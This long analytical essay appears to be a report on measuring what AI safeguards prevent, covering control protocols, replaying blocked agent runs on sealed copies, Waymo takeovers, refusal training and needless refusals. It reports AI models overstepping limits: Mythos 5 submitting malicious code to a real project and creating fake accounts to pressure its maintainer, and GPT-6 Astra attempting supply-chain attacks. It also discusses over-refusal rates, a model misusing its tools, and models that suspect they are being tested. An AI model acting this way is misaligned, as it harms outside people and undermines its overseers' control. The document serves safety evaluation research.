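The paper recommends a pilot of about 50 tasks to estimate the failure rate (*p*), recovery rate (*r*) and disruption rate (*d*) before switching an intervention on. For Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, the pilot gave a failure rate of 89%, a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The failure rate exceeded the resulting threshold of 82%, and the full test confirmed a small gain. But the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 pilot tasks, so the estimate of the disruption rate comes from very few cases. If the recovery rate were 7%, the threshold would be 89%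 and the expected gain would disappear.

The rule is only arithmetic, but the published estimates of *r* and *d* for the other two benchmarks are unreliable, so the success rates are better evidence. The pooled counts for GLM-4.7 are 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would mean a clear improvement, yet its success rate did not rise on either benchmark. For MiniMax-M2.1, the paper reports 7.3 disruptions per recovery, although its own counts of the two are nearly equal, at 62 and 61.

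Chance also produces recoveries and disruptions, because agents don't act identically each time. If Qwen-3-8B could always keep the better of two completed runs, its success rate on HotPotQA would rise from 57% to 68%. This suggests that on about 11 of every 100 questions, a plain second attempt succeeds after the first fails, which is more than the critic's 7 recoveries. Chance recoveries and disruptions cancel out on average in the net effect, but they inflate both *r* and *d*. An evaluator should therefore also run each task twice without the safeguard to see how often the result changes by chance. The split of 11 disruptions to 7 recoveries is also weak evidence of harm, since 18 fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly nearly half the time.

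Dai and Wang (2026) report a much more lopsided result in *AGENTGUARD*. They gave Claude Code 100 programming tasks, each with one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, and ran every task three times with the guardrails and three times without. The guardrails are instructions drawn from past failures. They don't intercept actions, so every run could continue.

| | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
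|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour, such as unauthorised changes | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Runs that avoided bad behaviour and finished all legitimate work | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Runs that refused or abandoned legitimate work unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |

In 41 tasks, abnormal behaviour occurred only without the guardrails, and in 3 only with them. Chance alone would not produce such a split. But the reviewers could tell which runs had guardrails, which may have influenced their judgements. Every task also contained a trap. Most ordinary tasks don't, so the guardrails would have less bad behaviour to prevent but might still cause unnecessary refusals.

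The rule *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*) gives a lost success the same weight as a prevented failure, which is reasonable for trivia questions but not for safety. In the earlier example, the monitor prevents 40 of 60 harms and ends 460 of 9,940 harmless tasks, so *r* is 67% and *d* is 4.6%. Under the rule, the monitor should be switched on only if more than 6.5% of tasks would do harm, and only 0.6% would. But the monitor ends 11.5 harmless tasks for each harm it prevents, so it is worth using if the average harm is more than 11.5 times as bad as a lost task, as a deleted database easily is.

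### What control protocols leave unobserved

AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its operators. Control protocols can replace, edit or halt an untrusted model's actions, and each intervention hides a different part of what would have happened without it.

| Intervention | What the log can show | What nobody observes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the action | The original proposal and what the substitute did | What the original would have done, and how the distrusted model would have followed it up |
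| Edit the action | Both versions and the result of the edited one | Whether the original would have done harm, and whether the edit removed useful work |
| Halt the run | The steps so far | Whether the model would have done harm, changed course or finished the task properly |

After the first replacement or edit, both the protocol and the distrusted model shape the run. The model's later proposals respond to a situation that the protocol has changed, so they are poor evidence of what the model would have done alone. Adding up the immediate effects of the replaced actions can miss harm, because several steps that are harmless separately can do damage together.

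The number of interventions doesn't show what the model intended. An edit that corrects an honest mistake can look the same in the log as one that prevents sabotage, so 50 logged edits could include 50 attempts at sabotage or none.

The benefit of an edit is also easy to overestimate. Sankar and colleagues searched for small corrections to 252 calls that their monitor had refused because of a wrong value, and found corrections that met the rules for 88 of them. In 22 of those 88 cases, the agent later made the corrected call itself. It completed 16 of those 22 tasks, compared with 7 of the other 66, but the agents that found the correction may have been more capable or had easier tasks. The researchers searched for corrections after the runs had ended, so no agent received one, and the effect of a correction on the rest of a task is unknown.

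An operator can measure how much harm occurs and how much work gets done while a protocol is running. To learn how much harm the protocol prevents, someone has to let the distrusted model's original actions take effect and follow the run to its end, which is only safe on a sealed copy of the system.

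## Replaying and continuing stopped runs in simulation

When a monitor stops an AI agent's task, the operator can save the state of the system, restore it on a sealed copy where the agent can do no damage, and let the task continue without the monitor. This comes close to showing what would have happened if the monitor had not stepped in, which a court can't do for a defendant it has detained. An agent may act differently each time, so the operator can restore the same state repeatedly and run several continuations from it, a method called branching.

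### Takeovers in driverless cars

Waymo tests its driverless cars with a trained driver at the wheel, who can take over if a collision seems possible. Like a block, a takeover hides what the car would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of such driving around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 18 real contacts with other road users. Waymo's simulations added 29 that would probably have happened if the drivers hadn't taken over.

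Each simulation starts from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data at the takeover. Waymo runs the driving software from there for a few seconds and checks whether the simulated car collides with anyone following their recorded path. That check alone can produce false collisions. Suppose the software starts braking for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the driver takes over and keeps going. In the simulation, the car slows down and the recorded car behind runs into it, because that car's driver had no reason to brake in the real event. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded path with a model of how a human driver would brake or swerve.

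| Type of contact | Real | Simulated after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| At an angle, as when a car turns across another's path | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| All | 18 | 29 |

The collisions that the drivers prevented mostly differed in kind from the real ones. In all 14 real rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car, and the person at the wheel can often do little to prevent that. Five of the eight most severe contacts were simulated. An evaluator who assumed that the prevented collisions resembled the real ones would have got both their type and their severity wrong.

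Counting every takeover as a prevented collision would have been even more misleading. It would exaggerate the benefit more than a thousandfold, because more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The figure of 29 is uncertain too, because Waymo modelled only one response to each situation, and small differences in reaction time can determine whether two cars touch. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

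Waymo had to simulate only a few seconds, but an agent's task may continue for hours after the point where a monitor stopped it. In the earlier example, the monitor stops 500 of 10,000 tasks, and 40 of the 500 would have done harm. If the operator runs ten continuations of each stopped task and 400 of the 5,000 do harm, the estimate is 40 prevented harms, with a standard error of about 2. Exempting a random tenth of tasks from stopping would also give 40 on average, but with a standard error of about 19 and about four real harms. Running more continuations reduces the standard error but doesn't correct a faulty copy. If the copy leaves out the backup service, the operator will count restorable deletions as harm in every continuation and overestimate how much harm the monitor prevented.

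### RESCUE

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied branching to simulated robot arms. Two AI models controlled the arms, turning camera images and written instructions into movements. Of the 1,562 original runs, 262 failed, all by running out of time at 220 steps. The researchers saved the complete state every 8 or 10 steps and ran 128,340 branches from 10,083 of the saved states. They added small random disturbances to the arm's movements to make the branches differ, and gave each branch only the steps that the original run had left at that point.

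The branches mean little unless a restored run reproduces the original, so the researchers tested whether it does. With the same random seeds, all 3,000 replays matched the recorded movements exactly. They also ran a stricter test without disturbances, in which a restored run should end as the original did. This test revealed that in tasks with artificial sensor noise, the restored robot was not receiving the same observations as the original. The researchers fixed this fault and reran the affected branches.

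An operator can check a coding agent's replays in a similar way, by restoring tasks that finished and seeing whether they end the same way again. A language model's replays won't always match the originals, but they should differ no more often than two ordinary runs of the same task do.

The researchers called a failed run recoverable if at least one of its saved states had an estimated chance of success of 50% or more. They compared a scripted recovery with letting the model continue. In the scripted recovery, the arm pauses, lets go of anything it is holding and pulls back before the model resumes control.

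| Model and tasks | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, varied tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, varied tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by moderate noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened by stronger noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable by either continuing or using the script, compared with 14 by continuing alone. Chance disturbances account for those 14. When the researchers removed the disturbances, continuing never succeeded in the 61 failures they could test, while the script still made 31 recoverable. But the same script reduced the number of recoverable runs for the weakened model. Whether a stopped run could have been saved therefore depends on what would have followed the alarm.

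### The break-even false-alarm rate

Even if a run is recoverable, acting on every alarm may not be worthwhile. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate how many false alarms an operator can tolerate if each alarm stops the run and starts a new one. They count the burden of stopping and resetting the robot as 1 and assume that a typical successful run counts as 0.1.

Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *a* the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and *f* the share of successful runs that trigger one. Each step costs *c*, a failed run lasts *T* steps, and the alarm comes at step *t*. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining steps. The average saving per run is

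*p* × *a* × *c*(*T* − *t*)

A false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. The operator pays 1 for the reset and *C* to complete the task from a fresh start, including the cost of any further failures, but saves *u*, the cost of the steps that the stopped run had left. The average loss per run is

(1 − *p*) × *f* × (1 + *C* − *u*)

Setting the loss equal to the saving gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

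*f*₀ = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *a* × *c*(*T* − *t*) / (1 + *C* − *u*)

An ideal detector catches every failure at the first step, so *a* = 1 and *t* = 0. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of the varied tasks, or once for every 6.3 successes. Stopping a failure immediately saves 220 steps, equivalent to 0.23 resets. A false alarm adds the equivalent of up to 1.30 resets, which cancels the savings from 5.7 detected failures. The detector therefore breaks even at one false alarm per 36 successful runs (5.7 × 6.3), or 2.8%. This limit on false alarms rises to 3.3% if they come early in long runs, because *u* is then larger. For π0.5, which failed less often, the range is 2.0% to 2.4%.

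Real monitors could tolerate even fewer false alarms. One raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress. It caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but only at step 133 on average. That left fewer steps to save, so its break-even false-alarm rate was 1.0%. The researchers had set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms added about 0.08 resets per completed task.

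Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, the usual measures of detection and timing favoured the monitor in 61 of 75 verdicts. Yet acting on the alarms was not clearly better than never intervening in any of the 15. One reason is that some of those measures can reward a score for tracking how long a run lasts. Every failure lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly.

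The formula suits robots that run out of time better than monitors that prevent damage, because it counts only the wasted steps and the reset as losses from a failure. If each of OpenVLA-OFT's failures also caused damage equivalent to five resets, and an immediate stop prevented that damage, the ideal detector could raise false alarms in about 40% of successful runs and still be worth using. The operator of a coding agent would also need to add a figure for harm to the formula, and the result would depend heavily on that figure.

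### Deployment Simulation

OpenAI regenerates parts of past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. In its method, Deployment Simulation, Williams and colleagues take a real conversation with an older model and keep a prefix, meaning everything up to and including one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and graders count misbehaviour in the replies. After the model's release, the same graders check real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was. The 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in which OpenAI measured rare misbehaviour come from this study.

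OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the simulation with the company's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused misbehaviour before and cover only banned content, such as hate or sexual material. In those categories, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the existing tests 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got 8 right and the existing tests 9. The paper puts the median error in the forecast rates at a factor of 1.5.

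The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model misuses its search tool as a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match its predecessor's rate of 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The 92% doesn't reflect this error because calculator hacking isn't banned content. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The researchers revised these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results.

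To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. The model and the conversation prefixes were the same as in real use, so any systematic difference had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared these answers with GPT-5.4's answers to prefixes from GPT-5.2's users, which isolates the effect of using older conversations. The total error is the product of the error from the simulated environment and the error from using older conversations.

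The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with a different pipeline from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since corrected. Unrepresentative prefixes may matter more for agents. When Sheahan and Carroll used public chats from 2023 and 2024, errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour related to agent tasks as for the others.

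### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step often depends on what a tool returns, such as a list of files or a web page. Letting an unreleased model use live tools could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees.

They gave the simulator the tool outputs from the original run and a copy of the code, as it stood at the time, to run commands on. It could also look up responses to similar calls in other tasks and read from network services without changing anything.

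To measure realism, another model was shown a real continuation and a simulated one from the same starting point and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% with all of it, where 50% would mean it was guessing. This test measures only plausibility. A simulator could invent a convincing list of files for a folder that an agent wants to delete, and the judge might have no way to tell. Whether the deletion does harm depends on which files were really there, so someone evaluating blocks needs the copy of the code much more than a simulator that produces convincing output.

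### From forecasts to blocked actions

Deployment Simulation forecasts model behaviour. OpenAI did not build it to evaluate blocks, and an operator would have to change most of the design to use it for that.

| | Deployment Simulation | Evaluating blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Random user messages | Blocked actions, plus some allowed ones as a check |
| Model | The new one | The one that proposed the blocked action |
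| First step | The model writes a new reply | The blocked action runs exactly as proposed |
| Length | One reply | The rest of the task |
| Safeguards | As in normal use | This monitor off, the others as the chosen comparison requires |
| Measure | Misbehaviour in the reply | Harm |

The first step matters because a model that restarts from the user's message may propose a different command. The operator would then learn what the model tends to do, rather than what the blocked command would have done.

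Checking the results is harder because a blocked action never has a real outcome, whereas OpenAI can compare its forecasts with real traffic after a release. The operator can replay allowed actions, whose outcomes it knows, and measure the environment error on those. But the copy may not work as well for blocked actions, which may involve unusual commands or outside services.

Releasing a few blocked actions at random can correct for errors in the replays. Suppose the operator in the running example replays all 2,000 blocked actions, and 120 do harm on the copy. Of the 100 actions released at random, 8 did real harm, but only 6 of those 100 did harm on the copy. The doubly robust formula uses the replays as predictions and corrects them with the releases. Each released action represents 20 blocked ones, so the estimate is 120 + 20 × (8 − 6), or 160 harmful actions.

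### Replays of a real incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, used replays to investigate an incident in its own testing. In July 2026, it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI ended all the runs within an hour of an alert.

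In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from the point just before it submitted the code. They had no saved copy of the internet to restore, so they gave the model a summary of its work so far, like those agents use when a conversation gets too long. A simulator without internet access generated the tools' responses for up to 50 turns, drawing on the original transcripts.

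The researchers also changed what the model knew while keeping everything else the same. They added up to 16 statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, even though it usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25. An operator could use the same design to compare a block with a milder safeguard, such as a warning.

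Simulation also lets an evaluator remove a safeguard that would be too dangerous to switch off in real use. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (Järviniemi et al., 2026) describes a test of an OpenAI model in invented scenarios, with its cyber safeguards off so that researchers could see what it would attempt. The model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 32% of runs. The test did not include the same runs with the safeguards on, so it does not show how many of those attempts they would stop.

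### A checklist for replays

1. **Does the result depend on anything outside the saved state?** A simulator can reuse recorded tool responses only while the agent repeats recorded steps. As a continuation departs from the original run, the simulator has to invent more. The evaluator should mark which results depend on invented responses, and should not count a deletion as harmful if the simulator made up the files.

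2. **Does the continuation run long enough?** Asif and colleagues looked at when agents first did something unsafe in 16 long conversations. None did so in the first four turns, half had done so by turn 11, and the last did so at turn 19. A replay that generated only the next response would have missed all 16. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but its preliminary tests concerned forecasts of misbehaviour in replies, which need not hold for damage that builds up over a task.

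3. **Does the model notice the simulation?** This can distort the results in either direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would have on the real internet. Newer Claude models rarely or never attacked, but they often suspected a test of their alignment and may have behaved better because of it. Starting from real conversations helps. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, classified 5.1% of OpenAI's simulated chats as tests, close to the 5.4% for real chats and far below the 99% or more for conventional evaluations. The evaluator should measure this in both replays and real runs, and shouldn't discard a replay just because the model called it a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 said the same about real people.

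4. **Does the harm happen only in the world?** The replays showed that Mythos 5 would keep attacking, but not whether the maintainer would have accepted the code. In the real incident, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Waymo could estimate how badly a simulated collision would injure people because national crash databases relate the speed and angle of an impact to injuries. Nobody has comparable records for leaked emails or sabotaged software, so an operator has to rely on the few incidents in which similar actions got through.

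## Measuring what refusal training prevents

When a monitor blocks a command, an operator can still run that command on a sealed copy of the system. A refusal from a trained model leaves nothing to run, because the model never wrote the answer. Counterfactual logging doesn't work either, because the refusal comes from the same weights as everything else the model writes, and nobody can switch it off for one request and leave the rest unchanged. An evaluator has to put the request to a different model, and every other difference between the two models then affects the result.

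Even counting refusals takes some care, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or agree to answer and then don't. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and judged each response by what it delivered. By that standard, the models complied fully 17% of the time and partly 4%. In 2% of cases, an error message indicated that a separate filter had blocked the request, so those cases shouldn't be credited to refusal training.

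### Choosing a comparison model

To measure what refusal training prevents, an evaluator needs a baseline model without that training, and a copy saved after instruction training but before safety training would be better than one saved before both. Developers usually train a model to predict text first and teach it to follow instructions later. A copy from the first stage hasn't learned to refuse, but it hasn't learned to answer questions either, and it may respond to a question with more questions. Many of its answers would be useless for reasons unrelated to refusal. The later copy exists only if the developer did instruction training before safety training.

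A helpful-only model is a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. It is usually the best comparison available, but it rarely matches the released model exactly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes tests of biological and chemical risk that used a helpful-only version from an earlier point in training. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks. Testers also found that the model made overoptimistic plans and gave dose figures that turned out to be guesses, and Anthropic thinks these faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. The company judged that the refusals and underperformance did not significantly affect its conclusions about risk, but they matter more when counting how many dangerous answers refusal training prevented.

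In principle, a developer could train two copies of a model identically except for the refusal examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) made a similar comparison with small models, although every version learned to refuse. All versions trained on the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety requests, and only the wording of the safety responses differed. Average scores on six general tests hardly changed. But on one of them, MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52% with one wording and 47% with another, while Mistral-7B scored 47% with the first and 51% with the second. Models trained almost identically can therefore differ in ability on a particular subject, and an evaluator could mistake such a difference for an effect of refusal training.

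The previous release is the easiest model to obtain, but it is the worst comparison for this purpose. It differs from the current release in knowledge and skill, and it also had refusal training. Comparing the two can show what changed between releases, but not how much refusal training prevents in total.

### A paired design

With a comparison model in hand, an evaluator can proceed as follows.

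1. Draw a random sample of real requests that the released model refused, and another of requests that it answered. The second sample can reveal harmful answers that the training failed to prevent.
2. Have both models answer each request several times in a closed setting, where no user sees the answers and no tool can affect the outside world. The released model has to answer again too, because it may refuse a request on some attempts and not on others.
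3. Remove the models' names, shuffle the answers and have specialists grade each one for accuracy, usefulness and potential for harm. A refusal is easy to recognise, but graders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or whether the other model refused.
4. Use the comparison model's answer to classify each refusal as having prevented a harmful answer, a harmless one or a useless one.

Both models receive the same requests, so differences in their answers can't be due to differences in what users asked. As with replies regenerated from logged conversations, the answers are only a sample, and the design leaves out requests that people never made because they expected a refusal.

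Graders need to read the refusals as well, because a refusal can still contain help. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request and then gave related practical details. In one case, it refused to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. The training prevented only the help that is in the comparison model's answer but not in the refusal, which may be less than the whole answer.

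A language model can do some of the sorting. The automated judge that Li and colleagues used agreed with people on 95 of 100 responses about whether a model had complied fully, partly or not at all. A judge that always answered "refusal" would have been right on 77 of them, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still high at 0.857 out of 1. However, it is much easier to judge whether a model complied than whether its chemistry is correct.

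The closed setting is essential because the evaluation produces the text that the training is meant to suppress. For the most dangerous topics, an evaluator may reasonably leave out some requests and report that the estimate doesn't cover them.

### What 1,000 refusals prevented

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 refusals and puts the same requests to four comparison models. All the counts are invented.

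| Comparison model | Harmful answers | Harmless, useful answers | Useless answers | Still refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally capable, never refuses | 300 | 600 | 100 | 0 |
| Equally capable, refuses 40 | 260 | 600 | 100 | 40 |
| Less capable, never refuses | 180 | 480 | 340 | 0 |
| Previous release | 40 | 150 | 60 | 750 |

By the first comparison, refusal training prevented 300 harmful answers and 600 useful, harmless ones. The other 100 refusals made little difference, because the answers would have been useless. Sampling error is modest, and the 95% interval for the number of harmful answers prevented is about 272 to 328.

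If the comparison model refuses 40 of the requests, we can't see whether its answers to them would have been harmful. Had it answered every request, the number of harmful answers could have been between 260 and 300. It would probably have been near 300, since a model with some remaining caution is likely to refuse the worst requests. Dropping the 40 refusals and scaling up the rest would give 271, which is probably too low.

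The less capable model writes a usable answer to only 180 of the 300 harmful requests. The evaluator would conclude that refusals prevented 180 harmful answers, with an interval of about 156 to 204. Sampling more refusals would narrow that interval but would not correct the estimate.

One way to correct for this is to test both models on harmless technical questions about as hard as the harmful ones. If the comparison model gives a usable answer to 60% of the questions that the released model answers well, the corrected estimate is 180/0.6, or 300. The harmless requests in the table are easier, and the less capable model manages 80% of them, so using that figure would give only 225. The correction assumes that the comparison model falls short by the same amount on harmful and harmless questions. Anthropic's helpful-only version might not meet that assumption, because it underperformed on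 some harmful tasks in particular.

A weaker model can also raise the estimate. If it writes confident but wrong instructions and the graders can't spot the errors, they will count useless answers as harmful.

The previous release refuses 750 of the same requests. Its 40 harmful answers are an estimate of what the new release's additional refusals prevented. An evaluator who took 40 as the total effect of refusal training would understate that effect by a factor of more than seven.

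### From harmful answers to added harm

If refusals kept harmful answers from 300 people, but 240 of them could have found equivalent instructions with a search engine, the refusals withheld new information from only 60. Most of those 60 might never have acted on it.

Researchers call the extra ability that a model gives someone "uplift". They measure it by comparing people with and without the model, as in the laboratory trial with novices. To find out how much uplift refusal training prevents, a study needs three groups with the same ordinary tools: one with no model, one with the released model, and one with a helpful-only version, which isn't trained to refuse. Suppose 20% succeed without a model, 22% with the released model and 30% with the helpful-only version. The helpful-only version then adds 10 percentage points and the released model adds 2, so refusal training prevents 8 points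 of uplift.

Many studies have no group working without the model and instead ask participants how they would have done without it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from two exercises in which specialists worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. In one, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. These answers were guesses, and even specialists may misjudge how they would have managed without a tool they have just relied on.

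Expert ratings also vary widely. Of the three chemistry specialists who rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable expert. The third gave it 0, which on Anthropic's scale means no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

### From red-team effort to risk

Refusals don't have to be perfect to prevent harm. If getting dangerous help takes months of effort, many people will give up. The UK AI Security Institute has tried to estimate risk based on this idea. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and then justify the conclusion that all this is enough. Such a justification is called a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular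 use.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a safety case for a hypothetical developer. Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that someone following a particular route to large-scale harm would need answered. Members of a red team are then paid to get those requests answered despite the safeguards, and they record how many answers they obtain and how long that takes. A separate test estimates how much time account bans would add.

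The developer then needs to know how the delay affects risk. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people keep trying. The expected yearly harm is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Experts estimate *p* for people with no AI assistant and for people with an unprotected one, which here means a helpful-only model. The red team's results then show how far the safeguards delay success. If a person makes *Q* requests a day, and getting *r* of them answered takes *E*(*r*) extra days because of the safeguards, then

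*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

The person reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose someone needs 60 answers at two a day, which takes 30 days with an unprotected model, and the safeguards add 60 days. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume 100 attempts a year, each with no chance of success before the required time and a 10% chance after it.

| | Days required | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes a year |
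|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Unprotected assistant | 30 | 40 | 4 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 10 | 1 |

Clymer and colleagues focus on the harm the assistant still causes with safeguards in place, which here is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7 successes a year. By the same figures, the safeguards prevent an estimated 4 − 1, or 3 successes a year.

An evaluator who uses the model for that purpose has to check which way its assumptions err, because assumptions that are cautious in a safety case can exaggerate how much harm safeguards prevent. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution, which in a safety case means overestimating the remaining risk. But if the developer doubles the assumed number of attempts to be safe, the estimate of prevented harm also doubles, from 3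 to 6.

The estimate also covers the combined effect of all the safeguards, which here include classifiers, identity checks and bans as well as refusal training. To isolate refusal training, the red team would have to repeat the test on a helpful-only model with all the other safeguards in place. If the delay fell from 60 days to 50, refusal training would account for 10 days, and its value would depend on how many people give up between day 80 and day 90.

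Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The approach works much better for slow, laborious routes to harm than for those that need only a few answers. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions that developers can instead argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. If that argument is right, refusals on the topic prevent little serious harm, however many there are.

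The safety case uses a scale from the 2025 study of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers to grade the red team's answers. An answer scores 0 if it is no help and 1 if it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. The developer therefore doesn't have to define how much detail is harmful, but the scale assumes that the unprotected model's answer is correct and useful. If that answer contains an error that makes the instructions fail, a protected model that repeats the error still scores 1. If the unprotected model is weak or still withholds details, a vague answer can score nearly 1, which makes the safeguards look worse than they are. The scale also can't show that an answer is better than the unprotected model's. Specialists should therefore check the unprotected model's answers before anyone uses them to grade others.

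### Needless refusals

An evaluator can measure needless refusals without a comparison model by using requests that are harmless by design, like the safe twins of Asif and colleagues. Anthropic tests its models on prompts that concern sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of them through the programming interface with no added instructions, and 0.34%, give or take 0.06 percentage points, on claude.ai, the company's consumer site. Its predecessor, Fable 5, refused 0.01% through the interface and 0.59% on claude.ai.

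The difference between the two settings comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the site gives the model. An operator can remove a system prompt for a single request, so its effect is much easier to measure than the effect of training. Fable 5.1 handled 94.67% of harmful test requests harmlessly without the system prompt and 99.53% with it.

Real traffic contains far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so the system prompt could cause more needless refusals than it prevents harmful answers, even though it reduced harmful answers by almost 5 points and raised needless refusals by only 0.34 points. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. At the tested rates, the system prompt would prevent about 5 harmful answers and cause about 340 needless refusals. The true number of needless refusals would probably be much lower, because most real requests have nothing to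 do with sensitive subjects.

These rates also omit some of the interruptions Fable users experience, because Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers it applies in production. A classifier's flag rate can't simply be added to the total, since some of its flags are correct.

Safety training doesn't have to cause so many needless refusals, either. Kim and Kim tested small models on harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the questions in one such test after training on responses that opened with a stock refusal and then explained it. It answered 71% after training on the explanations alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. An evaluator who compares refusal training only with no refusal training would miss that a different version of the training might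 prevent nearly as much harm while refusing far fewer harmless requests.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 look like a natural experiment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields have to apply for access.

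The application process makes the comparison misleading. Suppose that 20 of every 100,000 Fable requests would lead to harm without the stronger safeguards, that 5 do with them, and that vetted Mythos users cause harm with 1 request in 100,000. Someone who compared the two groups would find a harm rate five times as high with the stronger safeguards and might conclude that the safeguards increase harm.

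Comparing lost work has the opposite problem. Mythos users applied because they do work that the safeguards interrupt, while many Fable users may never ask about a virus or a software vulnerability. A low rate of interruptions among Fable users would therefore be weak evidence of how much the same safeguards would interrupt a security team's work.

Giving both versions the same tasks avoids these differences. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post about the previous release, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a computer's command line. The post attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The two versions have identical weights, so a difference in ability can't explain the gap, as it might in most helpful-only comparisons.

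On most interfaces, however, requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. The gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of blocking. For a dangerous request, the safeguards prevent only the help that Mythos would have given beyond what Opus 4.8 gives. The comparison can measure only the safeguards around the model, not refusal training, because Fable and Mythos have the same weights and so the same trained refusals.

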